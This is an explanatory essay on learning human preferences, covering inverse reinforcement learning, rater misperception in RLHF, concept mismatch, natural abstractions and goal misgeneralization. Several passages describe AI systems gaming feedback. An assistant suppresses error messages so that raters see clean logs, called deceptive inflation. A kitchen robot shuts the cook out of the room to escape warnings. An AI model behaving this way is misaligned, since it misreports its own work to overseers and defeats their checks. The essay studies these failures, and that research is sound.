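Armstrong builds on this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and matches his confident bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. An observer could learn more from how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or from what she tells her closest friends, but interpreting those signs requires assumptions about how people in love behave. Under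 the theorem, Alice could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly like somebody who wants money, though she wouldn't fit our usual model of humans. Armstrong therefore considers the problem impossible in theory but manageable in practice, if the learner is given the assumptions people already use.

A commenter on the essay objected that a person's method for reading other people is no easier to identify from behaviour than their preferences are. Armstrong agreed, but thought that both could be found by looking inside the person. His paper with Mindermann gives two short programs, each of which makes Alice match the bet. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches if it is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's manner and matches if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the code can see in which program Alice wants the money, as long as the variable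 names mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no variable names, so the learner would first have to solve the grounding problem of finding out what the brain's internal signals refer to.

*Learning human preferences* describes what a designer would have to supply. Suppose a learner knows every mechanism inside an agent but has no labels for the parts. It could swap the labels "belief" and "preference", since both parts take in information and both affect what the agent does. The designer can restrict the options by adding assumptions:

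- Preferences change more slowly than beliefs.
- A sudden change of preference usually comes with a personal crisis.
- A red face and shouting mean anger.

The learner can't work these out from observation, so somebody has to state them or provide labelled examples.

People disagree about how many examples a learner would need to separate wants from beliefs and biases. In a discussion with Armstrong, a commenter pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which already counts against the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replied that each such case excludes only a small part of a huge space of preferences, and that nobody had written down the "obvious" constraints in enough detail to make IRL work. Language models may have an advantage over the learners in this debate, because people constantly write sentences like "he only grabbed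 it because he thought it was cold". These sentences are labelled examples of beliefs and wants, although they include the writers' own misreadings. Armstrong leaves open the possibility that beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples don't separate them.

### How errors in the signal model carry into the reward

Once a learner has a signal model, the question becomes how wrong the model can be before it does damage. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. A person with reward function R produces the behaviour g(R), and the learner finds a reward function R′ that would explain it:

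f(R′) = g(R)

The error does no harm if acting on R′ leads to the same decisions as acting on R. Under the noisy-choice rule, the option with the highest inferred reward is the one the person chooses most often. For a single repeated choice, the learner therefore identifies the best option exactly when the person most often picks what is best for them. A wrong β is harmless here because it stretches or shrinks all the differences between options by the same factor, though it was not harmless when the robot had to weigh a "stop" against what it already believed. A consistent mistake is much worse because it can lead the learner to choose the wrong option.

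Suppose fetching the gloves takes 10 seconds, and lifting a certain pan without them carries a 1% risk of a burn. The cook thinks the risk is only 0.1% and uses bare hands. If the cook would give up 5,000 seconds to avoid a burn, this choice makes sense to them, since 0.1% of 5,000 seconds is 5 seconds, less than fetching the gloves takes. But a learner that assumes the cook knows the real risk infers that the cook would give up less than 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 seconds to avoid a burn.

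Later the robot can remove another 1% risk of a burn by taking 30 seconds of the cook's time. Removing that risk is worth 50 seconds to the cook, but the robot estimates that it is worth less than 10 and leaves the hazard in place. Because the signal model was wrong about a single probability by less than one percentage point, the robot inferred that avoiding a burn was worth less than a fifth of what it is actually worth to the cook.

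Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this problem in general. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour may differ from the assumed model while keeping the error in the inferred reward within any chosen limit. They also work out when a model tolerates small changes in the observed behaviour, and how much wrong parameter values matter. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presents the practical question as how much misspecification researchers need to remove. Researchers have tried to remove it by adding detail to the models by hand and by learning the models from data.

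In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues learn the planner from data, as a neural network, instead of assuming a particular bias. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this still requires an outside assumption. They either train the planner on tasks where the reward function is already known, or start it at roughly rational behaviour and let it adapt to what the person does. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a learned approximation lost more accuracy than this gained.

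Mistakes can also reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a dangerous hole with two prizes within reach. A rational person would move away from the hole whatever the prizes were worth, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal which prize they prefer. An optimistic person goes for the larger prize. A learner that accounts for the optimism can infer which prize the person values more, while one that assumes the person is rational might infer that they don't mind falling in.

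### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A person can also give misleading signals without being biased, because they can't see everything. Suppose a software assistant has to fix a fault in a program, and a rater judges its work from a log. An attempted repair works 60% of the time and leaves a clean log. If it fails, the log shows an error. The assistant can instead suppress the error message, which always gives a clean log but leaves the fault in place.

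A working repair is worth +1, a visible fault 0 and a hidden fault −1. The rater believes that a repair with a clean log works with probability q and otherwise has a hidden fault, so the rater values it at q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The assistant can also write a detailed log that proves the repair worked, but reading it lowers the rater's utility by 0.3.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to a trusting rater (q = 0.9) | How it looks to a suspicious rater (q = 0.4) |
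|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, short log | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Repairs, detailed log | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Suppresses the message | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

A system trained on the trusting rater's judgements learns to suppress messages, and one trained on the suspicious rater's judgements learns to write detailed logs. The repair with a short log is the most valuable option, but no value of q makes it look best. When a clean log looks good, suppressing the message looks better than repairing because it produces a clean log every time, while repairing does so only 60% of the time. When a clean log looks bad or neutral, the detailed log looks best.

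Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that this pattern is general. If raters see only part of what happens, standard RLHF favours whatever looks best to them. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparison with the policy that is really best:

- **Deceptive inflation** makes raters overestimate the results more than the best policy would, and looks better to them.
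- **Overjustification** makes raters underestimate the results less than the best policy would, but at a real cost.

In the example, suppressing the message raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.8. The detailed log lowers the suspicious rater's average underestimate from 0.72 to 0 but reduces real value by 0.18. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must show at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same observations and the policy that looks best has lower value than the best policy. Neither failure, as defined, requires intent by the system.

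The theorem applies to an ideal version of RLHF with unlimited comparisons and a rater who doesn't know which policy produced the log. A perfectly rational rater who did know the policy would make no such errors on average. In practice, raters may start to distrust clean logs after learning that a message was suppressed, but the table shows that general distrust only replaces one bad policy with another.

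### Modelling what the rater believed

If the rater approved of a clean log because they thought the repair had worked, the learner should credit the approval to a working repair. To do this, it needs to know q. Let a be the value of a working repair and b the value of a hidden fault. The trusting rater gives a clean log 0.8, so the learner knows that

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.8

The true values, a = 1 and b = −1, satisfy this equation. So do a = b = 0.8, and a = 0 and b = 8, which would wrongly treat hidden faults as very good. Lang and colleagues call this range of possible solutions the **ambiguity**. More ratings of the same log can't reduce it, even though the learner knows exactly what the rater believes.

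Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters in four cases where an assistant installed software and could hide error messages or write long logs. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. A learner that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three and missed it in the fourth because the ratings left some ambiguity. The ratings also left some ambiguity in one of the three successes, which they therefore attribute to luck.

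A rating of a different kind of log can determine a and b. Suppose the rater thinks this log is equally likely to come from a repair or a suppressed message, and gives it 0. Then 0.5a + 0.5b = 0, and the two equations have only one solution, a = 1 and b = −1.

The learner must also be nearly right about the rater's beliefs. If it takes the probability for this other log to be 0.51 instead of 0.50, it gets a ≈ 1.01 and b ≈ −1.05, which is close enough. But if the rater's probability for the other log is instead 0.88, almost as high as for the clean log, and the learner takes it to be 0.89, the learner gets a = 1.2 and b = −2.8. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small enough errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the errors about beliefs may have to be very small when the rater's beliefs hardly differ from one log to the next, as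 in the second case.

In these calculations the rater has a probability for every possible course of events, which is unrealistic for anything complicated. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as "the fault is gone" or "the code is readable". Each feature has a value to the person, and

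rating = Σ (how much of the feature the rater believes is present) × (its value)

true value = Σ (how much of the feature is really present) × (its value)

The learner has to know which features the rater thinks in, how much of each is really present in any course of events, and how much of each the rater believes is present after any observation. With enough ratings, it can then recover the true values if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes are present after some observation. In the log example, a repair that definitely worked, (1, 0), is 1.25 times the belief (0.9, 0.1) minus 0.25 times the belief (0.5, 0.5). Its value is therefore 1.25 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0 = 1, although the rater was never certain that any repair had worked.

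The method requires the designers to know what is really present, which is a demanding requirement. If they can tell a repair from a suppressed message, they could often tell the rater which one it is. The method is more useful when the evidence exists but is too long or too technical for a rater to take in. It also needs features that are easier to identify than the person's values. A model with the single feature "goodness" fits any rater perfectly, but the learner would already have to know how good everything is to use it.

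Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features in a rater's mind. They propose a richer model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent everything the true one can, and suggest building it from the internal features of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Such a system would need to predict the rater's beliefs, as the human simulator does, but would use the prediction to interpret the ratings instead of giving it as the answer.

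### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Designers can also leave the signal model as it is and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version April 2026) with people who compared short stretches of a van's driving on a grid. The van lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

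Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the stretch with more points in it, which the researchers call partial return. A different rule, regret, measures how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The rules disagree if one van picks up a coin while driving the wrong way and the other heads straight for the destination. The researchers taught everyone the scoring system and then tried to move their answers towards one rule or the other. The table shows how many answers agreed with the target rule, without and with each intervention:

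| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity next to each stretch | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then test them in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity isn't practical, because calculating it requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training worked well when people stayed in the game they had trained on, but those who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in a new game, and their answers didn't change. For partial return, the reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The groups were small, and in a version of the game with random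 events, rewording the question had no significant effect in the intended direction.

The learned reward functions usually improved too. But training people to use partial return made the learned reward functions worse, even though people's answers then fit the learner's model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return leaving the reward function poorly identified.

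The researchers say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is reasonable, since any survey has to tell people what its questions mean. However, after training, a person's answer may no longer refer to what they prefer. The participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained on regret gave an average of 6.3, and people trained on partial return gave 4.2. Many in the second group were probably reporting which path had more points, even when they liked the other one better.

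Training also doesn't correct what people believe about the events they are judging. The participants in these experiments could see the whole path and knew what everything on it was worth. A rater who has learned to apply the learner's rule perfectly will still apply it to the clean log and approve of the suppressed message.

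## Matching the person's concepts to the learner's

When a rater approves of a suppressed error message because they wrongly believe the repair worked, the learner can at least represent whether it worked. In other cases, the learner may have no concept that matches the person's. "Hot!" refers to something in the cook's picture of the kitchen, but the robot's model may divide the kitchen up differently and contain nothing that corresponds to it.

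### The pointers problem

The cook sees a lit burner, hears a hiss and infers that the pan is hot. A quantity that a model infers instead of observing is a **latent variable**. Most of the things people care about are latent variables in their models of the world, including trees, pans and other people's moods.

Wentworth, who proposed the communication prior, models a person as choosing the action a with the highest

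E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X is everything in the person's model, including the latent variables; u is how much the person values X; and E averages over what the person thinks might be true. The person wants u itself to be high, and the average is only their estimate of u.

Suppose a hot pan within a child's reach is worth −100 to the cook and a cold one is worth 0. The cook thinks there is a 10% chance that the pan is hot, so the cook's estimate of its value is −10. If the robot covers the burner's warning light, the cook may think the chance is only 1%, which would raise the estimate to −1. A cook who heard about this plan in advance would still estimate its value at −10, because covering the light doesn't cool the pan.

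Some commenters on Wentworth's essay argued that people care about the truth only because illusions tend to break down later. Wentworth's counterexample is someone who pays a company to etch their name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. That person would be unhappy if the company left the name off, even though they might never find out.

But u has a true value only if its inputs correspond to something, and they may not. For example, a person can want their ancestors' ghosts to be happy. A helper that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly, while a helper with a better model may have nothing in it that matches what the person cares about. Wentworth calls the task of finding what a person's latent variables correspond to, if anything, the **pointers problem**. Watching the person is of limited use, because their choices depend on their estimates and don't show how much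 they value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of some strangers.

One commenter objected that a system with a good command of English would already know what people's words refer to, leaving only the problem of making it care. Wentworth replied that the training also has to point at what he means, because a system that has learned to maximise button presses could understand a request perfectly and still aim only for the press. The objection seems fairly strong for everyday words in everyday situations, but it is weaker when the learner makes distinctions the speaker has never had to make.

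### When "hot" splits in two

Suppose the cook has only used iron pans and asks the robot to keep hot things away from the child. In the cook's model, "hot" is a single property. The robot's model has two variables, an object's temperature and the heat it would pass to a hand. With iron pans these rise and fall together, so the difference has never mattered to the cook.

Then the cook takes a sheet of foil out of the oven and ladles out a bowl of soup. The foil is at 200 degrees but holds so little heat that it usually doesn't burn the fingers. The soup is only at 75 degrees but scalds within seconds. The robot could extend "hot" to these cases in at least six ways:

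| What "hot" means | Iron pan, 200 degrees | Foil, 200 degrees | Soup, 75 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 degrees | Hot | Not burning, but hot | Not hot |
| Burns a hand | Hot | Not hot | Hot |
| Both | Hot | Not hot | Not hot |
| Either | Hot | Hot | Hot |
| The average of the two | Hot | Half hot | Half hot |
| Whatever the cook decides in each new case | Hot | Ask | Ask |

All six agree about every pan the cook has ever shouted at. Two of them leave the soup next to the child.

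A cook who was worried about burns would presumably choose "burns a hand" as the meaning of "hot". But if the same cook asks the robot to keep the leftovers hot until dinner, the temperature of the food matters instead. How to apply the word to new cases depends on why the person cares, so even a perfect definition of "hot" wouldn't be enough.

### A corridor with an extra square

A system can also face this problem with its own goal, if its designers define the goal in terms of an early model of the world and the system later replaces that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an **ontological crisis**. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. For example, designers might define temperature by the movement of atoms, and the system might then switch to quantum physics, where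 atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then using the old values. If U gives the value of each old state and φ is the translation, the value of a new state s is the average of U over φ(s). To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions and adjusts them until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a state into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give the same result as taking the step in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations.

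In his example, a machine's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as having four squares. It can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the second row below. The last row shows the same translation applied to a different goal.

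| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The machine goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It is also limited because the translation depends only on the two models' predictions, so it would treat "hot" the same way whether the cook was thinking of the child or the leftovers.

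### Who decides how a concept extends

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects to imposing a translation from outside, and uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might understand all these links without having a single variable for depression. It should neither make people believe that depression has been cured nor fall back on their cruder model.

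Demski suggests that the system use models that people would judge, by their own standards, to track what they care about well. Somebody can think that an excellent psychiatrist judges depression better than they do without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. They do have to believe that the psychiatrist's judgements correlate with the truth. If the system instead aimed for a correlation with people's own estimates, it could succeed by fooling them. By Demski's standard, the cook might trust a thermometer for iron pans, then learn about foil and stop trusting it for that.

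Wentworth still thinks a general method for matching models probably exists, as long as it reports an error when there is no match. He agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors. They therefore disagree mainly about how often errors will occur.

Demski imagines a community that justifies honesty and family duty by the need to please its ancestors' ghosts, which don't exist. A system might predict exactly how these people would react to learning this, but they might not trust that reaction and might want help thinking it through first. A critic replied that most of their values don't depend on ghosts, so they would go on protecting their families much as before. That seems right for many people, but it doesn't help with the values that do depend on something that doesn't exist.

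### When the person's picture leaves something out

A mismatch is easier to handle when the person's model is a simplified version of the learner's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers fast food.

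The remedy is to infer two things together, the reward function R and the person's simplified picture of how the world works, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On the first, anybody could reach both the bakery and the restaurant, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume, for illustration, that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

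| What Alice prefers and knows | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|
| Bakery, knows about unlocked buildings | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant, knows about them | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant, doesn't know | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If the learner assumes she knows, it uses only the first two rows and gives the bakery a 10% chance of being her favourite. If it starts with all four rows equally likely, it gives the bakery an 83% chance.

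Rane and colleagues ran the full version in three small grid worlds. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks that looked like obstacles but contained "notches" that a walker could pass through. They simulated walkers who preferred either goal and who either understood the notches or didn't. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but reached it in only one of the three grids. The ordinary learner inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink.

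They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred:

| Walker | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

People's answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.97) than with the ordinary learner's (0.76), but these figures are weak evidence because they come from only four scenarios. The 70% is better evidence because it comes from the case where the two learners disagree. But participants had read in the instructions that walkers might not notice the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason this way when they are told of the possibility.

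Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on what the learner loses by ignoring the person's picture:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest reward, d measures how far the person's picture is from the truth, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ = 0.9, rewards range from −1 to 1, and the person mistakes a door for a wall (d = 2), the formula limits the loss to 180. But total rewards can't differ by more than 20 in this case. The formula therefore allows for a large loss but doesn't show that one will occur, so the simulated walkers are the better evidence.

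The joint learner succeeded because the researchers gave it a list of two possible pictures, one with notches and one without, and its own model could express both. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless features a person might overlook. A learner also can't list a concept that its own model can't represent, as in the depression example.

### Learning values from similar examples

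Concepts also determine how a learner generalises from feedback. Suppose the robot hands a child a hot pan, and the cook gives this a score of −10. In a simple model, the robot predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the old score by the similarity between the two actions, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the robot groups actions by danger, as the cook does, handing over a knife might have a similarity of 0.8 and handing over a cold pan 0.1, so the predicted scores are −8 and −1. If the robot groups them by appearance, the similarities could be reversed, and it would hand the child the knife rather than the cold pan.

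*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how similar the actions were and scored them on ten values. The researchers then collected similarity ratings from 20 language and embedding models and built a simple learning program on each set. Each program chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, with the human scores as feedback. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

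The table shows how the results correlated with how human-like the similarity ratings were, for six of the ten values:

| Value | Average score on new actions | Number of bad actions while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Programs with more human-like similarities tended to score better on new actions for nine of the ten values. Difficulty was the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suggest that this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult. They also conclude that human-like representations make learning safer, but the evidence is mixed. The programs with more human-like similarities had higher average scores while learning for all ten values, but they took slightly more bad actions for morality, compassion,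 integrity and loyalty.

The effect was also much weaker when nine language models played the game directly. The correlation with the average score was only 0.1, probably because the models rarely chose immoral actions anyway. All the human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged them, so the study provides little evidence about learning one particular person's concepts.

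A more recent approach defines each value separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a value's name as a label and its meaning as a function that scores how far each option promotes the value. For a traveller, "efficiency" could be the negative of a trip's duration, so that shorter trips score higher. The function only has to reproduce the outcome of people's deliberation, not their reasoning, which is enough for familiar trips. But if the traveller's idea of efficiency also includes not having to change trains, and the fastest trips so far were all direct, the function could fit those trips and still misjudge a fast trip with a change, as in the "hot" example.

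### The case for shared concepts

There is good reason to hope such mismatches will be rare. Children learn new words from a handful of examples. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possible meanings, so a child who learns a word from five must already have a very short list of candidates. Adults evidently have similar lists, since they understand the child. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, which is part of why software can convert one model's embeddings into another's without paired examples.

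Wentworth calls the general idea the **natural abstraction hypothesis**. The hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that many different kinds of learner converge on roughly the same summaries. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and a few other quantities capture almost everything about them that matters on the other side of the room.

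Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this has to happen. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between them. Alice's variable is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
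- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

If and only if both conditions hold, Alice is guaranteed that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob uses.

Suppose two cameras film a burner from opposite sides. Each picture shows whether the burner is lit, along with random specks unrelated to the other picture. "Lit" is a natural latent because each picture shows it and the pictures have nothing else in common. Bob might instead use the entire left-hand picture as his variable, specks included. That also accounts for what the pictures have in common, and Alice can still read "lit" off it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either picture as his variable, so Alice needs one she can recover from each picture alone.

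The theorem also holds approximately. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always agree. The theorem guarantees that somebody who knows the bias has an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first answer, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

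This is a strong result for concepts that meet the conditions, because it covers learners that nobody has built yet. Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons why learners would tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the two parts, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be learned from either part alone, which suits a system that can't rely on any single observation.

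### What convergence leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover the foil, because its guarantee applies only when the cook and the robot make the same predictions, and only the cook expects a burn from touching it. Once the cook has touched some foil, their predictions may agree again. But by then the cook, like the robot, has two concepts, and still has to decide which one the original request was about.

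Learners with different senses may also form different concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that a system without colour vision may have no concept of blue, however well it learns. A more powerful learner may have less use for human concepts, too. People treat a coin toss as random because they can't calculate how the coin will land, and a system that could calculate it might not need the idea of a 50% chance.

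Values are a harder case than physical objects. *Convergence of abstractions* observes that people share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies in a given situation. Defenders of the hypothesis often claim only that the things people care about are natural abstractions, even if their values aren't. The cook and a neighbour can mean the same thing by "hot" and "child" and still disagree about how close a child may stand to the stove.

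Even a shared concept is useful only if the learner connects it to the right signal. Wentworth and Lorell say that Alice and Bob would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. Charlie Steiner has argued that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others, depending on how strongly efficient learners favour them. Focusing on the more natural ones would leave fewer candidates, but the person might not mean the most natural one.

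The strawberry labeller's belief that there is a strawberry on the pedestal shows in both her face and her button press, and once you know the belief, you learn little more about the press from her face. Her belief is therefore close to being a natural latent too, so a learner that looks for natural concepts could still settle on what she believes instead of whether a strawberry is there.

### Whether "human values" names one thing

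Steiner goes further in a 2022 essay that advises researchers to talk less about "the human's utility function". A collection of atoms doesn't come with a utility function. People assign preferences to one another as a convenient way to describe what they do, and there are several reasonable ways to do this. On this view, a learner can't find the one true set of values, however good its data.

Wentworth had already answered a similar argument in the discussion of the pointers problem. Suppose he programs a utility function into a robot. An engineer could describe the robot as a circuit, a program or a collection of control loops, and might assign it different goals at each level, but "the utility function I programmed" still refers to one definite thing. So having many descriptions doesn't rule out a definite referent. But the example doesn't show that people have one, because nobody programmed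 a utility function into them.

A commenter on *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* thinks the question is mostly irrelevant, because researchers don't yet know how to make a mind reliably pursue any given target, so a deliberately vague name for the target does no harm for now. This is reasonable while the task is to get a robot to respond to a hot pan instead of to the shouting, since the cook's wishes about the pan are clear enough under any sensible description.

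The ambiguity can matter more when the learner is more powerful. In the discussion of the pointers problem, another commenter compared human values to fractions that approximate pi, such as 3, 22/7 and 355/113, which are all useful although none equals pi. Using 22/7 makes the calculated circumference about a millimetre too long for a wheel one metre across, but about 16 kilometres too long for a circle as wide as the Earth. Similarly, two descriptions of the cook's values might imply the same choices in the kitchen but different choices for a far more powerful system.

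## Testing whether a trained system follows the referent or the form

A manufacturer trains a kitchen robot on a cook's shouted warnings, and the robot learns to keep its arm away from hot pans. During training, hot pans and shouting always occur together, so good behaviour under the same conditions doesn't show which of them the robot follows. To find out, someone has to watch the robot when only one of them is present.

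### Tracking across environments

Armstrong's practical criterion is that a symbol is grounded to the extent that it tracks its referent across many environments, reliably enough for an outsider to use it as evidence. He compares a digital thermometer with a meteorologist who is determined to know the temperature of a room. On most days, the thermometer's reading matches the meteorologist's estimate. But if sunlight falls on the thermometer, or it loses power and flashes 99.99, its reading goes wrong and stays wrong. The meteorologist would notice and move the thermometer or measure the temperature some other way.

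How much a symbol is worth as evidence can vary between environments. Suppose the robot has an internal alarm that makes it pull back. In environment e, the alarm's value as evidence of a hot pan is

P(alarm | hot pan, e) / P(alarm | no hot pan, e)

Suppose that with the cook in the room, the alarm goes off for 95% of hot pans and 5% of cold ones, a ratio of 19. If the alarm follows the shouting, then with the cook out of the room it goes off for 5% of pans, hot or cold. The ratio is then 1, so the alarm gives no evidence about whether a pan is hot. A tester who lumps all the evenings together could easily overlook this, because if the cook is out on one evening in a hundred, the overall ratio is still about 18.8.

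Poor tracking can have other causes. The same meteorologist, off duty, might guess carelessly while still knowing what temperature is, so Armstrong also accepts evidence from an agent's internal model of how temperature works. Some cases require judgement, such as when a trusted colleague lies to the meteorologist and the resulting wrong estimate may reflect misplaced trust rather than ignorance of temperature. A symbol can also track one thing well and another badly. A language model may predict better than any person how text about snow leads to text about cold, and still be a poor guide to the weather.

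During training, form and referent change together. They can come apart because circumstances separate them, because the learner produces the form itself, because a tester alters the form, or because the same message arrives in a new form. Each of these gives a test:

| Test | In the kitchen | Result that shows form-following | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the features | Leave a hot pan on the stove while the cook is out | The robot reaches straight past the pan | Features that nobody thought of separating |
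| Offer a shortcut | Let the robot control the kitchen door | It shuts the cook out and leaves the pan on the heat | Shortcuts the robot hasn't found yet |
| Edit the form | Play the same warning at twice the volume | It treats the same pan as more dangerous | Cases where the form carries meaning, as loudness may |
| Change the sender or medium | Have a guest give the warning, or send it as a text message | It ignores the warning | A new sender who means something different |

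### Separating features that always occurred together

In the best-known result of this kind, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin at the far end of every level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correctly specified, since it was always for the coin. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it.

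Later work suggests that a trained system may follow the referent in some situations and the form in others, so asking whether an agent pursues the coin or the end of the level can be too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) examined an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the same corner. The researchers found that the agent pursued different goals in different contexts. Eleven channels in its network tracked the position of the cheese, and the researchers could partly steer the agent by changing them.

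In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a version with pictures. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". A system learns to get reward for "happy" pictures, then gains the ability to change the text and starts producing unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. His group built a benchmark in which a system has to notice that the face and the word no longer match, and propose a separate meaning for each.

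People see that these pictures have two features, but a learner may not. Armstrong's simpler example is a picture of one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A learner could classify these by the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of fragments, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one would show that the top and bottom can differ. Pictures that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another would suggest a different way to divide the picture into features. So a test of this kind is limited by the combinations somebody thought to include.

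Armstrong expects the intended meaning to be fairly easy to find among the candidates. If a system trains on videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" will always fit best, since the videos are what it received. But he thinks "happy people" is much easier to fit to the data than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons, though he says he hasn't proved this. Even if he is right, the system needs some reason to pick the second-best fit.

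### One person's preference and everybody's habit

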